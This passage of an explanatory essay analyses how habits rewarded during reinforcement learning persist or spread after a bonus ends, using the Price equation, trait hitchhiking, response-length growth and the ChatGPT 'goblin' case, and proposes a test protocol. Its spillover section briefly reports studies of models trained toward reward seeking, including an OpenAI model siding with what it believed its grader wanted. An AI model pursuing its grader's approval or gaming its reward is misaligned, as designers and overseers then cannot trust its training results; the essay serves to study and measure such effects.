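Ending the bonus doesn't by itself stop agents from sending empty messages, because setting λ to zero doesn't undo the changes the bonus has already made to their parameters. If an orchestrator launches a pointless sub-agent in 80% of its attempts when the bonus ends, it will keep doing so in about 80% of attempts at similar tasks. The rate will fall only if further training favors attempts without the pointless launch.

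### The Price equation

In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) derived an exact expression for how the average level of a trait changes in one training step. It turned out to be the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes a population.

Let x be a prompt, a an attempt at it, and s(x, a) a score for the trait. In the orchestrator example, s is 1 if the attempt contains a pointless launch and 0 otherwise. Before the training step, each pair of prompt and attempt has probability P, and the average level of the trait is

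T = E[s] = Σ P·s

The step changes each probability from P to P′. The ratio ω = P′/P measures how strongly training reweights the attempt. Its average under the old probabilities is 1, because the new probabilities also add up to 1:

E[ω] = Σ P·(P′/P) = Σ P′ = 1

The new level of the trait is

T′ = Σ P′·s = Σ P·ω·s = E[ωs]

Subtracting the old level gives

ΔT = E[ωs] − E[s] = E[ωs] − E[ω]·E[s] = Cov(ω, s)

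The change therefore equals the covariance between the trait and the reweighting. This assumes that training doesn't make any previously impossible attempt possible. The full equation has a second term for traits whose score changes during the step, such as a pattern in the model's internal activations. That term is zero for a trait visible in the output, because a transcript with a pointless launch gets the same score whichever version of the model wrote it.

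For a habit that an attempt either has or lacks, the covariance becomes

ΔT = p(1 − p)(ω₁ − ω₀)

where p is the share of attempts with the habit, and ω₁ and ω₀ are the average reweightings of attempts with and without it. Suppose a step makes the 80% of attempts with a pointless launch 5% less likely, so ω₁ is 0.95. The other 20% must then become 20% more likely, so ω₀ is 1.2. The change is 0.8 × 0.2 × (0.95 − 1.2) = −0.04, and the rate falls from 80% to 76%.

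### What happens when the bonus ends

Reward affects the equation only through ω. Once the bonus is gone, group-relative training should tend to make attempts with a habit less likely if the habit lowers the task reward. If the habit doesn't affect the task reward, that reward doesn't systematically make the habit more or less likely.

In the door game with its discount of 0.95, a second, empty message lowers the return from 0.95 to 0.90, so continued training should gradually remove it. Without a discount, the pair earns 1 either way, so the rate of empty messages may drift up or down by chance, and the task reward doesn't push it back to where it started. A penalty for moving away from a reference model can push it back if the reference is the model from before the bonus, but it helps preserve the habit if the reference is the model from after the bonus.

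A useless habit can grow after the bonus ends. Soubki and colleagues call it trait hitchhiking when training amplifies or suppresses a trait that the reward doesn't target. Suppose that after the bonus ends, four of the eight attempts in a group each launch one useful sub-agent and one pointless one, and succeed. The other four launch nothing and fail. GRPO gives the successful attempts an advantage of +1 and the failed ones −1, so it reinforces the pointless launches along with the useful ones.

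A very common habit is also hard to remove because training rarely sees the alternative. If 99% of attempts show the habit, only about 8% of groups of eight contain an attempt without it:

| Share of attempts with the habit | Groups of 8 with an alternative | Groups of 64 with an alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.6% | almost 100% |
| 90% | 57% | 99.9% |
| 99% | 7.7% | 47% |
| 99.9% | 0.8% | 6.2% |

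In the remaining groups, every attempt has the habit, so comparing their rewards can't show how much the habit lowers them. Even when a group includes an attempt without the habit, the comparison is noisy. If the habit lowers the success rate from 90% to 80%, for example, an attempt without it still fails one time in ten. A penalty per message, or on any other unwanted trait, is limited by the same shortage of alternatives. The designer may first have to make attempts without the habit more common, for instance by fine-tuning the model on some successful ones.

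### Experiments on traits the reward ignores

Soubki and colleagues first checked the equation in a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. Each action had a hidden quality that determined how likely it was to earn a reward. It also had or lacked a trait that didn't affect the reward but could be correlated with quality. Over 2,000 GRPO updates, the trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative.

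They then trained a language model with half a billion parameters, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a user's suggested answer, such as B. The model earned a reward only for the correct answer, whether or not it matched the suggestion. The researchers varied how often the suggestions were right and trained three models in each condition for 100 updates. Each update used 16 questions, with eight responses per question.

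The test of how far a model followed suggestions used 512 questions, each with two different wrong suggestions. It measured how much more often the model chose a wrong answer when the user suggested that answer than when the user suggested the other wrong one. This difference is 0 if the suggestion has no effect and 1 if the model always copies it.

| Suggestions correct during training | Models that ended up copying almost every wrong suggestion |
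|---|---|
| No suggestions | 0 of 3 |
| 10% | 0 of 3 |
| 25% | 0 of 3 |
| 50% | 1 of 3 |
| 75% | 2 of 3 |
| 90% | 2 of 3 |

With four options, a suggestion that is right 25% of the time is no better than a random guess. At 50%, a model that can't yet do the arithmetic doubles its success rate by copying. Learning to calculate would help more, since models trained without suggestions answered 99% of the questions correctly when no suggestion was present, while a model that always copies would be right only half the time. Yet one model trained in the 50% condition was still copying when training ended. This may be because a model that nearly always copies produces few calculated answers for training to reinforce. Longer training might have broken the habit.

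Models trained under the same condition can differ, so a designer who sees no lasting habit after one training run has only weak evidence that the next run will also avoid one.

In a third experiment, Soubki and colleagues tracked 15 features inside a 2-billion-parameter model as it learned school mathematics. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into separate components. Initially, five features were associated with correct answers, five with wrong answers and five with neither. Over 20 updates, the first group generally became more active and the second less, while the third changed little overall. Most of the change came in the first three to five updates, although accuracy kept improving after that. The researchers trained only the layers above the one they measured, so that a feature's score for a given text couldn't change. They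 acknowledge that this may be impractical in ordinary training.

The equation's estimates closely matched the measured changes in both language-model experiments. In the arithmetic task, the average estimate for each condition was within 0.016 of the measured change at the end of training. The equation holds by definition, so the match mainly shows that a designer can estimate the covariance from a sample. To do so, the designer generates attempts with one saved version of the model, scores them for the habit and calculates their probabilities under that version and the next. In the simulation, sampling at least 64 attempts per update kept the error in the total change to about half a percentage point, while smaller samples produced errors of up to 2.4 points.

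The method requires the later version of the model, so it can explain a change only after it has happened. It is still useful while the bonus weight λ is falling. If the covariance for empty messages is positive after λ reaches zero, something other than the bonus is now making them more common.

### Costly traits that grow anyway

Training doesn't always reduce a habit that is associated with lower reward. Lin, Fang and Yan (2026), in *Steepest Paths First*, trained the small model Qwen3-0.6B on mathematics problems with GRPO. Among the model's attempts at the same problem, longer ones were on average slightly less likely to be correct. Yet its average response grew from 585 tokens to about 964 after ten training steps and to more than 2,000 after 40. Accuracy rose by 26.4 percentage points.

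The Price equation still holds here, because it uses the covariance of length with ω rather than with reward. Training doesn't adjust the probability of each attempt separately. It changes parameters that all the attempts share, and some directions of change affect the model's output far more than others. Lin and colleagues split the covariance between length and reward into contributions from different directions k, plus a remainder:

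Cov(length, reward) = Σₖ zₖrₖ + remainder

Here zₖ and rₖ describe how length and reward vary along direction k. Under an idealized form of training, the initial change in length is instead

Σₖ μₖzₖrₖ

where μₖ measures how sensitive the model's output is to a small step in that direction. Suppose one direction contributes +1 to the covariance and has a sensitivity of 50, while another contributes −2 and has a sensitivity of 1. The covariance is −1, but the change in length is 50 − 2 = +48.

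In all three settings that Lin and colleagues tested, the formula correctly predicted whether responses would grow or shrink early in training. In one setting, where the prompt asked for an immediate answer, responses shrank from 28.8 to 8.0 tokens within five steps. But real GRPO differs from the idealized version. When the researchers replayed the first training step, it shortened responses slightly overall. They attribute the later growth to updates in the sensitive directions adding up over many steps.

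Longer responses weren't really a drawback in this case. The researchers found the most sensitive direction without using any rewards, then moved the model's parameters along it by a distance taken from an earlier training run. This alone made responses 4.2 times as long and raised accuracy by 13.77 points. A model may write more on attempts that are going badly, which would make length correlate with failure even if longer reasoning helps.

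The same confusion can arise in teams, because agents may send more messages when they are stuck. A negative correlation between messages and success is therefore not enough to predict that messages will become rarer after the bonus ends. Deleting or replacing the messages gives a better estimate of how much they reduce success, but the designer still has to measure how often agents send them in further training.

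### Why habits spread to other tasks

A habit can also appear on tasks where the designer never gave the bonus. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) addresses the general problem with Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same compute, favors strategies that work across many environments, such as working out what will earn reward.

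The blog post *Physics of RL* describes a toy model that gives one reason for this. Each attempt uses either a general pattern of reasoning or task-specific skills. When the general pattern earns more reward on one task, the model being trained becomes more likely to use it there and, to a smaller extent, on similar tasks. These effects add up across tasks.

To see why variety matters, suppose every rewarded attempt at a task strengthens a local rule by one unit on that task only, and a general habit by one unit on that task and half a unit on every other. After 100 rewarded attempts at a single task, both have gained 100 units on it. If the designer spreads the same 100 attempts evenly over ten tasks, each local rule gains only 10 units, while the general habit gains 10 + 90 × 0.5 = 55 on each of the ten tasks. It also gains 50 units on an eleventh task the agents never trained on.

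"Always launch a sub-agent" is a general habit of this kind, while "launch sub-agents when a question covers many companies" is more specific. A designer who rewards launches on a wide variety of tasks may therefore teach the general habit, even if launches help on most of those tasks. This application to participation bonuses is untested. *Physics of RL* also presents its result as a hypothesis, and its model rests on strong assumptions, such as that improvement with the general pattern and improvement without it are completely separate.

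Evidence from language models is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that an OpenAI model sided more with what it believed its grader wanted as reinforcement learning progressed. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate this with the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. This kind of training therefore does not inevitably produce a general tendency to seek reward.

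People also find it hard to predict which behaviours will spread. *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover* (megasilverfist, 2026) describes an experiment in which a group fine-tuned models to show more or less of each of 24 tendencies, then measured the effect on all 24. The group invited outsiders to predict the results. The best outside entry had an average rank correlation of 0.36 with the measured effects, or 0.28 if its blank predictions count as zero. A correlation of 0 would mean the predictions contained no information, and the highest achievable score was about 0.85. The experiment used supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning, but it gives designers a reason to measure the spread instead of relying on theory.

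### The goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a rewarded habit that spread. After GPT-5.1 launched, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often and "gremlin" 52% more often. The models used the creatures in metaphors, and the habit became more noticeable in later versions.

OpenAI traced the habit to training for an optional personality called Nerdy, which told the model to be playful. Responses with this personality made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's output but contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so the average Nerdy response had about 78 times as many mentions as the average other response. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked, the reward for the personality tended to score outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than outputs for the same problem without either word.

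OpenAI applied this reward only when the prompt called for the Nerdy personality. Mentions were much rarer without that prompt, but during training they rose by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it.

The habit could then spread further because OpenAI used some of the models' outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate them. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples with goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality as an option, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

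OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favored creatures and filtered the words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, so OpenAI added an instruction against goblins to its coding assistant, Codex.

The spread to other prompts is the best-supported part of this account because OpenAI tracked both rates during training. GPT-5.5 is a less clear example of a habit outlasting its reward. Its training began before OpenAI had found the cause, so the old reward may have contributed along with the reused data. OpenAI also doesn't report a comparison model trained without the Nerdy reward.

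The case concerns style in one company's chatbot, not participation in a team. Participation might spread less easily, because launching a sub-agent takes more resources than using a metaphor. But it could spread the same way if a designer rewards launches on some tasks and later trains new models on the transcripts.

### A test for lasting habits

A designer can find out which habits outlast a bonus by measuring the same behaviour at several stages and in several settings. The measure should be specific, such as the share of attempts with a message that neutral text could replace without changing the result. The designer should also measure useful participation, because the bonus has failed if that disappears when λ reaches zero.

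| Test | What the designer runs | What would indicate a lasting habit |
|---|---|---|
| Before the bonus | The starting model on a fixed set of test tasks | None, since this gives the baseline |
| During the bonus | Saved versions from the bonus period, on the same tasks | None yet, since this shows how strong the habit became |
| After the bonus | Several later versions, trained on the task reward alone | The rate stays above that of the comparison model |
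| Unpaid settings | Tasks where the designer never paid the bonus, including some where participation can't help | The rate rises there too |
| New partners | Agents from other training runs, an untrained model and a partner that never replies | The agent participates as much as before, even when it gets nothing back |
| Successor models | Fresh copies of the starting model, fine-tuned on the team's transcripts | The copies show the habit without ever receiving the bonus |

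The comparison model should be trained the same way, but with λ at zero throughout, because habits such as long messages can develop without a bonus. Suppose empty messages appear in 60% of attempts when the bonus ends and in 55% 1,000 training steps later. If the comparison model's rate is 6% both times, the bonus's effect has fallen from 54 percentage points to 49, so about 91% remains. The designer should take several measurements after the bonus ends, since a single one can't show whether a habit is slowly disappearing or has stabilized.

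Detecting even a small increase, such as a rise from 5% to 10%, takes about 435 attempts per model for an 80% chance of success at the usual significance level. Those attempts should come from several training runs, because the copying habit varied a lot between runs in the arithmetic experiment.

In the settings without the bonus, a designer could tell both the scout and the runner where the prize is, and let the scout see that the runner knows. A scout that has learned when messages help should then stay silent, while one that has learned to send messages regardless will keep sending them.

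When agents have invented their own code, a new runner won't understand the scout's symbols, so a low success rate in tests with new partners is not evidence of a bad habit. The designer should instead check whether the scout changes how much it sends in response to what its partner does.

For the successor test, the designer can fine-tune one copy on all the successful transcripts and another on only the successful transcripts without the habit. If both copies show the habit, either the filter missed some examples or the second copy learned the habit indirectly from a related behaviour. The designer can train a third copy on the comparison model's transcripts to measure how much of the habit comes from imitating successful teams in general.

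### Partial tests in published studies

Some studies of rewards for participation and cooperation have run parts of this test. Moonshot annealed Kimi K2.5's bonuses but didn't report what share of launches were still useless afterward. Park and colleagues tested discussion agents on a task the agents hadn't trained on, but measured accuracy rather than empty participation. Piche and colleagues tested their trained cooperators with unfamiliar opponents, but in the same games they had trained on.

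Lupu and Precup came closest to testing how agents behave after an incentive is removed. They disabled gifts and the beam in Harvest and found no lasting restraint. However, this removed the agents' means of giving and punishing rather than a bonus from the designer, and the test covered only one game.

None of these four studies ran the whole protocol, and none trained new models on the agents' outputs to see whether a habit passed to them. Another published study may have done so.
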